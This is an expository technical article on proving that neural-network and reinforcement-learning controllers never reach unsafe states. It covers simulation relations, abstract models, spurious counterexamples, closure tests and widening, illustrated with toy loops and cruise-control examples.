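# Proving that a learned controller is never unsafe, however long it runs

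## A learned controller in a loop, and what it means never to be unsafe

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the readings of a machine's sensors to the machine's next action. Engineers mostly train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs the controller in a simulator, scores each run with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists robotics and autonomous systems among the applications. In November 2022, a research team ran such controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville to smooth the traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of its kind. A learned controller can also work without a robot or vehicle. Aurora, for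 example, is a neural network that sets the rate at which a computer sends data into the Internet. Amir, Schapira and Katz use it as a test case in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software, that a system has some property in every possible run. For a controller, the property is often that the machine never enters a state its designers have ruled out, such as a collision. A controller such as cruise control has no last step, so the proof has to cover runs of unlimited length, but the computation that produces the proof has to finish.

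### The closed loop

The environment has a state xₜ at each step t, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Sensors turn the state into an observation yₜ, which may leave things out and may be slightly wrong. The controller π maps the observation to an action uₜ, and an update function f gives the state that follows. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, set the loop up in essentially this form:

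- observation: yₜ = g(xₜ) + dₜ
- action: uₜ = π(yₜ)
- next state: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

The disturbance wₜ represents effects that f leaves out, such as wind or a slope in the road, and dₜ is the sensor error. Their values are unknown in advance, but wₜ is assumed to lie in a set W and dₜ in a set D. A run may begin anywhere in a starting set X₀, and it must never enter the unsafe set B.

The controller and environment together form a closed loop, because each action affects the next observation. This loop is also called a neural feedback loop or a neural network control system. One run produces a trace, the infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … Even a single starting state has infinitely many traces, because the disturbance can take any value in W at every step. The equations and the sets together make up the detailed model, and a proof is about this model rather than the physical car.

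To train a controller, Bacci and colleagues put probability distributions on X₀, W and D, and the simulator draws values from them. Verification, however, must cover every disturbance within the bounds, no matter how unlikely the simulator is to draw it.

The loop also makes this problem different from the better-known one of checking an image classifier, because a controller's action influences the next state, while a classifier's answer has no influence on the next image. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can be robust to small input errors at every step and still drive the system into danger, because the errors compound over a long run.

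Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants called biases, and applies ReLU to every result. In a toy network from Amir and colleagues, the inputs 1 and 3 give weighted sums of 18 and −3, ReLU turns these into 18 and 0, and a last weighted sum gives the output 54. If the controller has to pick from a short list of actions, it has one output per action and picks the action with the largest output. Proofs can use the fact that each unit is either on (it copies its input) or off (it gives zero), and that once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear function. But the number of patterns can make proofs difficult. Bacci and colleagues used two hidden layers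 of 64 units for their cruise controllers, which in principle allows 2¹²⁸ patterns, although far fewer can occur with only two inputs.

### Two example loops

Adaptive cruise control is the standard driving example. A controller drives a car behind another on a straight road and must never hit the car ahead. In Bacci and colleagues' version, the state holds the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The controller receives only the gap and its own car's speed, each with a possible small error. The lead car keeps a constant 28 metres per second, about 100 km/h. Every tenth of a second, the controller chooses either to accelerate or to decelerate its car at 1 metre per second squared. The unsafe set contains every state in which the following car has reached or passed the lead car.

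Bacci and colleagues remark that a controller that always brakes would be safe but useless. One of their two reward functions therefore penalises straying from a chosen gap between the cars, which pulls the controller towards the region where a mistake is dangerous. The example is also awkward because both cars' positions grow without limit, so the full state never repeats, even after the gap has settled.

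The second loop is small enough for pencil and paper. The state is a single number x, the controller observes it exactly, and the update is

next x = x + u + w, with u = −0.5x and |w| ≤ 0.1.

The run starts somewhere in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1.5. One can picture a car's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, with a controller that steers half of the error away at each step while the wind pushes. The controller is a genuine ReLU network with two hidden units:

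u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

For positive x the first unit is on and the second is off, and for negative x it is the other way round. The following run starts at the right-hand end of the starting set. The wind blows left for three steps and then turns.

| Step | x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | u | w | next x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
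| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | +0.1 | 0.075 |

Nothing goes wrong in these four steps, but they come from only one starting point and one sequence of gusts. The proof must cover all starting points, all sequences of gusts and all later steps.

### Safety properties

The technical meaning of "safety" used here is older than learned controllers. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used the word for a property which states that something will not happen. The programs ran several processes at once, and Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few of them were supposed to terminate. In Lamport's first example, two processes run forever, one putting messages into a buffer with room for b of them and the other taking them out. The safety property is that the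 number of messages always stays between 0 and b. The cruise control problem is nearly the same, with the gap in place of the number of messages.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, set out the formal definition. A property P is a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to P. P is a safety property if the following holds for every infinite sequence σ:

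if σ is not in P, then there is some i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ is in P.

In words, every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. Staying out of the unsafe set fits this definition. If the cars collide at step 40, every trace that begins with the same 41 states (steps 0 to 40) violates the property.

A liveness property, by contrast, states that something must eventually happen, such as the car reaching its chosen gap. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the event may still happen later.

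Under this definition, one finite run that ends in B is enough to refute safety, and anyone can check that run by replaying it. Proving safety requires ruling out such a run at every length.

### Why checking N steps leaves step N+1 open

Proving that the loop is safe for N steps does not in general prove that it is never unsafe, however large N is. A small change to the toy loop shows this for any N. If we make the controller always output 0 and shrink the disturbance bound to 0.5/N, the state moves by at most 0.5/N per step. From a start in [−1, 1], it cannot get beyond 1.5 within N steps, so a proof over N steps correctly succeeds. But if the state starts at x = 1 and the disturbance pushes it up by the full 0.5/N at every step, it is at exactly 1.5 after N steps and unsafe one step later.

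In the example with N = 1,000, disturbances drawn evenly from the allowed range mostly cancel out, and a typical simulated run drifts by only about 0.01 in 1,000 steps. The unsafe run needs a drift of more than 0.5, so a tester could simulate for a very long time without seeing anything suspicious.

Training has the same limitation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates tasks that last a fixed time from tasks that go on indefinitely, where the time limit serves only to make the training experience more varied. Cruise control is the second kind. Bacci and colleagues capped its training episodes at 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second each, or 100 seconds of driving. Under their simpler reward, one point per step without a crash, they required an average score of 1,000 before they tried to verify a controller. A controller with that score completed all its test runs without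 a crash, but it might still be losing a centimetre of gap at every step. A car that started 30 metres behind would then crash after five minutes.

Such failures also occur in controllers that nobody designed to fail. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined controllers for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Their controllers are decision trees (chains of threshold tests on the state), which are easier to verify than neural networks. Every step without a failure earns reward, so the reward fully covers the safety condition. They selected six controllers with near-maximal reward and ran a verifier on them. The verifier proved all six safe over 10 steps, the length that earlier work on this task had considered. It could not prove any of them safe over 200 steps, and for one of them the proof reached only 27.

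A failed proof does not show that the controller is unsafe, because the verifier of König and colleagues works with sets somewhat larger than the true ones and ran out of memory on some controllers. But for two of the six controllers, they also found actual runs that break the safety condition before step 200. One of these fails from 12 of 10⁸ sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has roughly one chance in 8,300 of hitting a failure, so an ordinary evaluation would almost certainly have passed this controller, and so would the 10-step proof.

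Most verification software nevertheless checks only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Only three entries in the table of tools that Marzari and colleagues compiled cover more than one step. The ARCH competition compares tools that handle the whole loop. In its cruise control problem, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the lead car suddenly brakes and the tools have to show that the gap stays safe for the next 5 seconds. With one action every tenth of a second, that makes 50 steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a finite horizon T in its definition of a neural feedback system. *Vancomycert* (2026) gives the usual reason for the limit: approximation errors compound from step to step until the computed sets are too large to prove anything.

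The first version of Amir and colleagues' tool had the same limit. It used bounded model checking, which searches all states reachable within k steps of a starting state. This can find a violation within those steps but cannot prove that none occurs later. A bounded proof may be enough for a task that ends, such as parking a car, but it covers only the first part of the run for a controller that stays switched on.

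### Abstract models and over-approximation

Since there are infinitely many traces and each is infinite, a proof cannot go through them one by one. Instead, one can reason about a simpler system, the abstract model, which allows every behaviour of the detailed one and possibly more. Its states are often sets of detailed states. For cruise control, one could divide the possible gaps and speed differences into cells. One cell might hold all states with a gap between 10 and 11 metres and a closing speed between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. One then draws an arrow from cell P to cell Q whenever some state in P can move to some state in Q in one step. If there are finitely many cells, a computer can examine every arrow.

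Grouping states into cells loses information. The abstract model may have arrows from P to Q and from Q to R even though no real run goes from P through Q to R, because the states that come from P all land in a corner of Q that does not lead to R. The abstract model can therefore have traces that the detailed model cannot produce. These make the abstract model less precise but do no other harm. A missing arrow would be much worse, because the abstract model could then omit the one real run that ends in a crash.

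Over-approximation is the same idea applied to a computed set, which must contain every state that can occur and may contain others. In the toy loop, one step from the starting set [−1, 1] leads exactly to the states in [−0.6, 0.6]. The set [−0.7, 0.7] is an over-approximation, so a proof could still use it. If a program left out the wind, it would return [−0.5, 0.5], and any safety proof based on that set would be invalid, even if the loop happened to be safe.

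A method that over-approximates may therefore fail to prove that a safe loop is safe, as may have happened with some of the CartPole controllers, but it never declares an unsafe loop safe. To extend this guarantee to every step, we need to know that each detailed run has a counterpart in the abstract model and that no new states can appear later. A simulation relation between the two models establishes the first, and the closure test checks the second.

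## How a proof about an abstract model covers every run of the detailed one

A safety proof carries over from the abstract model to the detailed one if the two models' states can be paired so that every step of the detailed model has a matching step in the abstract one. Such a pairing is called a simulation relation, though it has nothing to do with running a controller in a simulator.

### The three conditions

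Write x → x′ if some allowed disturbance and sensor error take the detailed state x to x′ in one step. The abstract model has its own states, arrows and starting states, and some of its states count as unsafe. Let R be a set of pairs (x, a), where x is a detailed state and a is an abstract one. R is a simulation relation if it meets these conditions:

- Start condition: for every starting state x, there is an abstract starting state a with (x, a) in R.
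- Step condition: if (x, a) is in R and x → x′, then there is an abstract state a′ with a → a′ and (x′, a′) in R.
- Unsafe-state condition: if (x, a) is in R and x is unsafe, then a is unsafe too.

A detailed state may have several partners, and an abstract state usually has infinitely many. Together, the start and step conditions are essentially what Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) call a forward simulation in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, though their definition also allows internal steps that do not appear in the trace. The unsafe-state condition adds the property we care about. *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (2026) states this condition as its equivalent contrapositive, that if an abstract state has the good property, so does every detailed state paired with it.

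Pairings other than "x lies in cell a" are possible. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) compresses x with a neural network and pairs x with the cell that contains the compressed point. Because the compression is learned, the unsafe-state condition holds in that method only with a stated confidence.

The idea goes back to Milner's *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971). Milner wanted to show that two programs carry out the same algorithm even when they store their data differently. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces a handwritten memo from 1970 in which Milner gives the example of a program that replaces every occurrence of a character with a given word, so that "foo" becomes "fbarbar" when "bar" replaces "o". The programmer thinks of strings, but the code manipulates arrays of characters. Milner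 suggested proving the ideal string program correct and carrying the result over to the real array program. In the memo, the real program "simulates" the ideal one, whereas most authors now say that the abstract model simulates the detailed one.

### From single steps to infinite runs

Suppose R is a simulation relation and the abstract model can never reach an unsafe state. Take any run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the detailed model.

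1. By the start condition, there is an abstract starting state a₀ with (x₀, a₀) in R.
2. The run continues with x₀ → x₁. By the step condition, there is an a₁ with a₀ → a₁ and (x₁, a₁) in R.
3. The same argument applies at every later step. Once we have aₜ with (xₜ, aₜ) in R, the step xₜ → xₜ₊₁ gives us an aₜ₊₁ with aₜ → aₜ₊₁ and (xₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) in R.
4. Each choice extends the earlier ones and never revises them, so together they form one infinite abstract run a₀, a₁, a₂, …
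5. If some xₜ were unsafe, then aₜ would be unsafe by the unsafe-state condition. But the abstract model never reaches an unsafe state, so no xₜ is unsafe.

The two models have different kinds of state, so we use labels to compare their traces. We label each detailed state "safe" or "unsafe". A safe abstract state allows only the label "safe", while an unsafe one allows either label because it may stand for both safe and unsafe detailed states. Steps 1 to 4 then give trace inclusion, which means that every label sequence the detailed model can produce is also possible in the abstract model.

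The proof never uses the length of the run, and each condition concerns only a single state or a single step. According to *Almost Fair Simulations* (Correnson, Kuhn and Finkbeiner, 2026), one of the main benefits of simulation is that it replaces reasoning about whole executions with local checks.

### The toy loop in seven cells

In the toy loop, the next x is 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1. Runs start in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1.5. We cut [−1.5, 1.5] into six cells of width 0.5 and put everything else into a seventh cell called "outside", which is the only unsafe abstract state. A border point such as 0.5 belongs to both neighbouring cells.

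As in the cruise control grid, there is an arrow from P to Q if at least one move from P to Q is possible. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) calls this rule existential abstraction. Since 0.5x + w increases with both x and w, the ends of each cell give the full range of next states.

| Cell | Values of x | Range of next x | Arrows to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
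| 1 | −1.5 to −1 | −0.85 to −0.4 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.6 to −0.15 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.35 to 0.1 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.35 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.85 | 4, 5 |
| outside | below −1.5 or above 1.5 | below −0.65 or above 0.65 | 1, 2, 5, 6, outside |

The relation pairs each x with every cell that contains it, and the abstract starting states are cells 2 to 5. The start condition holds because these four cells cover [−1, 1]. For the step condition, suppose x lies in P and moves to x′, and let Q be any cell that contains x′. Then there is an arrow from P to Q, because x is a state in P that moves into Q. The unsafe-state condition holds because a state with |x| above 1.5 lies only in the cell "outside".

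The arrows from cells 2 to 5 lead only to those same cells, so "outside" is unreachable. By the proof above, no run of the toy loop is ever unsafe, as long as the wind stays within its bounds. The run in the earlier table (1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05, 0.075) matches the abstract run 5, 4, 4, 3, 4.

The row for "outside" did not affect this search, but the table includes it because the step condition applies to every pair in R, including pairs that no run visits. Lynch and Vaandrager note that in practical proofs, people almost always establish some invariants first, which lets them ignore unreachable pairs.

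### What goes wrong without each condition

Dropping any one of the conditions allows a false proof. For example, without the start condition, we could enlarge the starting set to [−1, 1.6] and leave the abstract starting cells as they are. "Outside" would still be unreachable from cells 2 to 5, but a run that starts at 1.6 would already be unsafe.

Without the step condition, the arrows could be wrong. Suppose gusts can reach 1.1, but someone copies the arrows from the table, which assumes gusts of at most 0.1. A run can now go from 1 to 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6. The abstract model has no arrow from cell 5 to "outside", so it still looks safe.

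Only the unsafe-state condition connects the argument to safety. Without it, we could pair every detailed state with a single abstract state that is labelled safe and whose only arrow leads back to itself. The start and step conditions would then hold for any system, even one that crashes immediately.

A subtler problem arises when the abstract model is stuck, meaning that it has a reachable state with no outgoing arrow. In the example with gusts of 1.1, if a program builds only the six numbered cells and discards any step that leaves the grid, the abstract model has no unsafe state. The step condition fails because the move from 1 to 1.6 has no match, but a program that examines only the abstract model's infinite traces would not detect this. In the extreme case, where every abstract run eventually gets stuck, there are no infinite traces, so any claim about all of them is true. The "outside"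 cell is there to catch steps that leave the grid.

Lynch and Vaandrager give an example in which a model that always stops can match every finite run of another model but not its infinite run. A clock ticks for ever, while a countdown timer may start from any whole number, ticks down to zero and stops. For any finite number of ticks there is a countdown that long, so every finite trace of the clock is also a trace of the timer, but no countdown goes on for ever. The step condition rules this out as a simulation, because whichever number we pair with the clock's first state, the timer eventually has no step to match the next tick. Matching the finite traces would be enough to prove safety, since every violation happens at a definite step, but not to prove that something eventually happens.

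If the detailed model's update function is undefined at some state, for example because it divides by zero, the step condition holds there automatically because there is no step to match. This does not happen in the closed loops considered here, because f and the controller give a result for every state.

### Spurious counterexamples

In the cell model, cell 5 has an arrow to itself, so 5, 5, 5, … is an abstract trace that stays in [0.5, 1] forever. The toy loop has no such run. A state in cell 5 stays there for the next step only if x is at least 0.8, since 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5, but a state that has just come from cell 5 is at most 0.6. The arrow is correct because a run can go from 1 to 0.6, but no run can take it twice in a row. The cell model allows the second step because it doesn't record where in cell 5 the state is.

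In the detailed model, |x| is below 0.5 from step 2 onwards, because it is at most 1 at the start, 0.6 after one step and 0.4 from the second step on. In the cell model, though, the trace 5, 5, 5 violates this claim. This is a spurious counterexample, an unsafe trace of the abstract model that the detailed model cannot produce. A violation in the abstract model may therefore correspond to a real run or result from the lost detail, and one has to check the detailed model to find out which.

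The weaker claim that |x| is eventually below 0.5 is also true, but no argument on this cell model can prove it, because the model contains a trace on which it is false. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into one state, "go", that state gets an arrow to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" for ever, even though the real light always returns to red.

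"Eventually" claims can still carry over. Clarke and colleagues prove that existential abstraction preserves every property in a logic called ACTL*, whose formulas make claims about all runs, provided the labels in the formula do not distinguish between states that the abstraction merges. If the abstract light always returned to red, the real one would too. But merging states tends to create loops, and a single loop can make an "eventually" claim false in the abstract model. A loop does not violate safety as long as it stays among safe states.

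Adding a fairness condition, here a rule that no run stays in cell 5 for ever, might repair the cell model. But the three conditions of a simulation relation ignore such rules, so in general the matching abstract run that the proof constructs could be one that the rule excludes. Correnson and colleagues develop stronger relations for models with fairness conditions, in which a fair detailed run always has a fair match, and they verified the soundness proofs with the Rocq proof assistant. A simpler repair for the toy loop is refinement, which here means cutting cell 5 in two at 0.7 to remove the loop from the cell model.

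Spurious counterexamples also occur with trained networks. Bacci and colleagues analysed one cruise controller with several shapes of abstract set. With rectangles, the abstract gap between the cars shrank to zero, which would be a crash. With a shape designed to keep track of the gap, they proved the same controller safe. Their procedure correctly reports such an abstract crash as "inconclusive". Program-analysis researchers call spurious counterexamples false alarms. The overview *Abstract Interpretation* explains that they cannot be eliminated entirely because, by undecidability, no tool can be sound, always finish and also prove every true property of every program.

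A stronger relation, called a bisimulation, would exclude them. It is a pairing that works as a simulation in both directions, so every abstract step also has a detailed match from every paired state. If the labels agree too, the two models have the same traces, and every abstract violation also occurs in the detailed model. Our pairing for the toy loop is not a bisimulation. For instance, the abstract model can stay in cell 5, but no wind keeps the detailed model in that cell when it starts from 0.6. *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) recounts that researchers in computer science, modal logic and set theory arrived at bisimulation at roughly the same time. A safety proof doesn't need a bisimulation, and requiring one forces the abstract model to keep every distinction that affects later labels.

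### Trace inclusion without simulation

Simulation implies trace inclusion, but the converse is false. Suppose the detailed model is a car that drives along a road to a fork and then turns left or right, staying on the road it has taken for ever. The abstract model has two fork states, both labelled "fork". One leads only to the left and the other only to the right:

- detailed: road → fork, then fork → left or fork → right
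- abstract: road → fork-L or road → fork-R, then fork-L → left and fork-R → right

Both models have the same two traces: road, fork, left, left, … and road, fork, right, right, … Yet there is no simulation relation that respects the labels. When the detailed car reaches the fork, we have to match that step with fork-L or fork-R, but fork-L can't match a right turn and fork-R can't match a left turn. The proof method requires us to choose the matching state before we know the car's next step.

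Lynch and Vaandrager describe two ways around this. If the abstract model is deterministic, so that the labels seen so far fix its state, then trace inclusion does imply that a forward simulation exists. Otherwise, we can use a backward simulation, which finds a match for the earlier state once the later one is given. In the fork example, we pair the detailed fork with both abstract ones and choose between them after seeing the turn. A backward simulation also guarantees inclusion of infinite traces if each detailed state has finitely many partners.

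Failure to find a simulation relation does not show that the abstract model misses a run. People still use forward simulation, partly because it is much faster to check. For two finite models, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a simulation exists, whereas deciding trace inclusion is PSPACE-complete and the known algorithms can take exponential time. The more important reason for controllers is that existential abstraction provides the relation, so nobody has to search for it. In the toy loop, R is "x lies in the cell", which works once the arrows are complete. The hard part is making sure that no arrow is missing.

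### When the controller is still open

So far the controller has been fixed. Only the starting state, the wind and the sensor error can vary, so ordinary simulation is the right tool.

In synthesis, the engineer instead builds an abstract model of the environment alone, computes a safe controller for it and transfers that controller to the detailed system. The controller now makes some choices and the environment makes others, but ordinary simulation does not distinguish between them. Suppose the controller in the toy loop can choose u freely. With u = 0, a gust can take 0.55 to 0.45, so the abstract model has an arrow from cell 5 to cell 4. A planning program that treats this arrow as an available move would be relying on a gust in the right direction, and from 0.9, which is also in cell 5, no gust is strong enough to reach cell 4.

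Alternating simulation separates the two kinds of choice. For every pair (x, a) in the relation, it requires that:

for every abstract action û there is a detailed action u such that, for every x′ that u can lead to, there is an a′ that û can lead to, with (x′, a′) in the relation.

The engineer's controller picks û on the abstract model, and the definition guarantees that the detailed model has a u with the same guarantee, whatever the environment does. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) uses an approximate form of alternating simulation, which allows an error of ε, to treat the environment as an adversary. If the disturbances have known probabilities, a probabilistic simulation relation instead carries a lower bound on the probability of success from the abstract model to the detailed one, as in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*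 (2026).

Paulo Tabuada's 2009 book *Verification and Control of Hybrid Systems* is the standard reference for this approach. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) cites it for computing controllers on finite models, and proves that any smooth control system restricted to a bounded, closed region of states has such a model. The paper names the size of these models as the main limitation.

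The transferred controller may also need more information than the abstract one, because the definition lets u depend on the exact state x and not only on the abstract state a. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) gives small examples in which a controller that knows only the current cell cannot work. This is a limitation for a machine whose sensors give only approximate readings. The problem does not arise with a trained network, because nobody transfers a controller. The network already acts on the observation, and the proof is about what the network does.

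### One computed set per step

Many verifiers for neural networks do not lay out cells in advance. They start from the set of starting states and compute a new set at every step, following the method of abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced for computer programs in 1977. An abstract state a is now a description of a set, such as the two ends of an interval, and γ(a) denotes the set that it describes. The verifier has a function F that takes one description to the next. F is sound if the following holds for every a:

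if x is in γ(a) and x → x′, then x′ is in γ(F(a)).

A sound step meets the step condition if we pair x with a whenever x is in γ(a) and give each a one arrow, to F(a). The start condition then requires the first set to contain every starting state, and the unsafe-state condition requires that a set count as safe only if it contains no unsafe state. A sound step therefore gives a simulation relation, and the proof for infinite runs applies without change. If the verifier cuts a set into pieces and follows each piece separately, a has several arrows, and the pieces together must cover all the next states.

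For the toy loop with intervals, F takes [l, h] to [0.5l − 0.1, 0.5h + 0.1]. Starting from [−1, 1], it gives

[−0.6, 0.6], [−0.4, 0.4], [−0.3, 0.3], [−0.25, 0.25], …

No interval here contains an unsafe state. The second interval also proves that |x| is below 0.5 after two steps, which the cell model could not prove. The intervals give tighter bounds because their ends move with the reachable states, whereas the cell model rounds the result up to whole cells at every step.

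The cell model's one advantage is that it is finite, so a search through its seven cells has to end. The intervals keep shrinking towards [−0.2, 0.2] without repeating, so a program that only computed them would never finish. It needs another way to show that the rest of the sequence is safe.

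## How a finite computation settles an infinite run

A program can stop computing new sets once the earlier sets cover every state in the latest one. In the toy loop this happens after one step, because the starting interval [−1, 1] contains the next one, [−0.6, 0.6]. Every state the loop can be in after step 1 is also a possible starting state, so later steps cannot reach any new states.

### The closure test

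Let X₀ be a set that contains every starting state, and let each Xₜ₊₁ contain every state that the detailed model can reach in one step from Xₜ. Bacci and colleagues check two conditions after every step:

- closed: Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁
- safe: none of the sets X₀, …, Xₖ contains a state of the unsafe set B

If both hold for some k, no run is ever unsafe. To prove this, let I be the union X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁.

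1. Every starting state is in I, because it is in X₀.
2. No step can leave I. Suppose x is in I and x → x′. Then x lies in some Xᵢ with i ≤ k − 1, so x′ lies in Xᵢ₊₁. If i + 1 is less than k, then Xᵢ₊₁ is part of I. If i + 1 equals k, then x′ is in Xₖ, which lies inside I because the test succeeded.
3. A run therefore starts in I and stays there at every step. I contains no unsafe state, so the run never visits one.

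Points 1 and 2 make I an inductive invariant, a set that contains all starting states and that no step can leave. The proof only requires each set to cover the successors of the one before, so over-approximations are enough. Miné makes the same point about program analysis in *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, where a set that one step does not enlarge is enough for soundness and requiring an exact solution could be too restrictive.

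The test compares Xₖ with all the earlier sets because a system may be safe without ever settling down. Suppose there is no wind and the controller in the toy loop overcorrects with u = −2x, so the next state is −x. Starting from [0.5, 1], the sets alternate forever between [0.5, 1] and [−1, −0.5]. Neither contains the other, but X₂ equals X₀, so the test succeeds at k = 2.

If the first condition fails, the program computes another set and tries again. If the second fails, it stops without a proof, because the unsafe state may be spurious.

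### Finite abstract models always close

On a finite abstract model, the test must eventually succeed. If we change the toy loop so that runs start in [1, 1.5], cell 6 is the only abstract starting state in its seven-cell model. The arrows lead from cell 6 to cells 4 and 5, and from those to cells 3, 4 and 5. The third step gives cells 3, 4 and 5 again, so the test succeeds at k = 3.

In general, suppose the abstract model has n states, of which m are starting states. Each time the test fails, the latest step has found at least one new state. That can happen at most n − m times, so the test succeeds by step n − m + 1. For cell 6 the bound is 7 steps, and the search needed 3.

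A finite model therefore has a horizon long enough to count as a full proof. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, call it a completeness threshold: if no violation occurs within that many steps, none occurs at all. For "never unsafe", one such threshold is the number of steps to the farthest reachable state, taking the shortest path to each state. Starting from cell 6, the farthest reachable cell is cell 3, which is two steps away, so a two-step check is enough. The closure test needs a third step to confirm this, but it can be run without knowing the threshold in advance. That is useful because finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as the original problem. The smallest threshold for a safe model is 0, so computing it would also determine whether the model is safe.

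The threshold can also be enormous, since it can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The cart and pole would need a grid with four axes, for position, speed, angle and angular speed, and with 100 cells along each axis the grid has 100 million cells. This is a worst case, however. Kenneth McMillan had proposed several ways to detect closure, and Clarke, Kroening and colleagues mention that closure came before the threshold in every example McMillan tried.

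The detailed model has infinitely many states, so counting them gives no bound. The drifting loop with disturbance 0.5/N already showed that no single horizon works for every loop.

### When the exact sets never close

Exact computation can go on forever even when the loop is obviously safe. Suppose the toy loop starts in [0, 0.05] instead of [−1, 1]. The next table compares the exact intervals with those from a program that rounds both ends outward to multiples of 0.05 after each step.

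| Step | Exact interval | Rounded interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] |
| 1 | [−0.1, 0.125] | [−0.1, 0.15] |
| 2 | [−0.15, 0.1625] | [−0.15, 0.2] |
| 3 | [−0.175, 0.18125] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| 4 | [−0.1875, 0.190625] | [−0.2, 0.2] |

After t steps the exact ends are −0.2 + 0.2/2ᵗ and 0.2 − 0.15/2ᵗ. They keep moving outward but never reach −0.2 or 0.2, so every exact interval contains states that no earlier one did. The rounded intervals stop growing at step 4, which gives the invariant [−0.2, 0.2]. No run reaches its two end points, but including them lets the computation finish.

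The rounded computation was bound to stop because the 61 multiples of 0.05 between −1.5 and 1.5 form only 1,891 intervals, counting single points. The program must eventually either repeat one of these intervals, after which the sequence cycles, or produce an interval that overlaps the unsafe set.

A computation on a coarser abstract model can finish where one on an exact model cannot, but too much rounding causes a false alarm. Rounding to whole numbers still works here because it gives [−1, 1] and step 2 adds no new states. Rounding to multiples of 2 gives [−2, 2] after one step, which contains unsafe states.

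### Widening

Unlike rounding, widening depends on how the set is changing. The program compares the old interval with the new one, and if an end has moved outward, it pushes that end further out than the step requires.

In the toy loop, the first step takes [0, 0.05] to [−0.1, 0.125], so both ends have moved. The crudest widening rule replaces each moving end with infinity, which gives the whole number line. That set is closed, but it contains every unsafe state. A gentler rule moves each end to the next value on a list that the engineer supplies, such as ±0.5, ±1 and ±1.5, which gives [−0.5, 0.5]. One more step leads to [−0.35, 0.35], which lies inside [−0.5, 0.5], so the proof is complete at k = 2.

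The program can then tighten the result with ordinary steps, a process called narrowing. The interval [−0.35, 0.35] contains both the starting set and its own successor, [−0.275, 0.275], so it is also an invariant.

Program analysts need widening because, as Miné explains, the guarantee that plain iteration stops applies to lattices of finite height, in which no chain of ever larger sets can go on forever. Intervals with real end points allow endless chains, as the exact column of the table shows. Under a widening rule, the widened set must contain the new one, and every sequence of widened sets must eventually stop changing. Monniaux (2009), in *A minimalistic look at widening operators*, found that many of the other customary requirements, including that the sets keep growing, are not useful for proving correctness. The proof of the closure test is consistent with this, since it works unchanged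 for widened sets, which still cover every successor.

### Closing the cruise control loop

For the cruise control problem, Bacci and colleagues tried octagons, which bound pairs of quantities, including the gap between the cars. The abstract cars never crashed, but the run never returned to states it had already covered, because octagons also bound each car's position along the road, which keeps growing. A polyhedron with hand-picked directions for its sides worked because it bounds the gap and the speeds but leaves the positions free, so a state 3 kilometres down the road falls into the same set as a state near the start.

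The following table gives their results with a 300-second limit per controller. In the bouncing-ball problem, the controller can hit a ball downward to keep it bouncing. The average closing step includes only the controllers they proved safe, and the last column converts it to simulated time.

| Problem | Proved safe | Average closing step | Simulated time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing ball, rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 23.7 s |
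| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 20.3 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 46.7 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 22.6 s |
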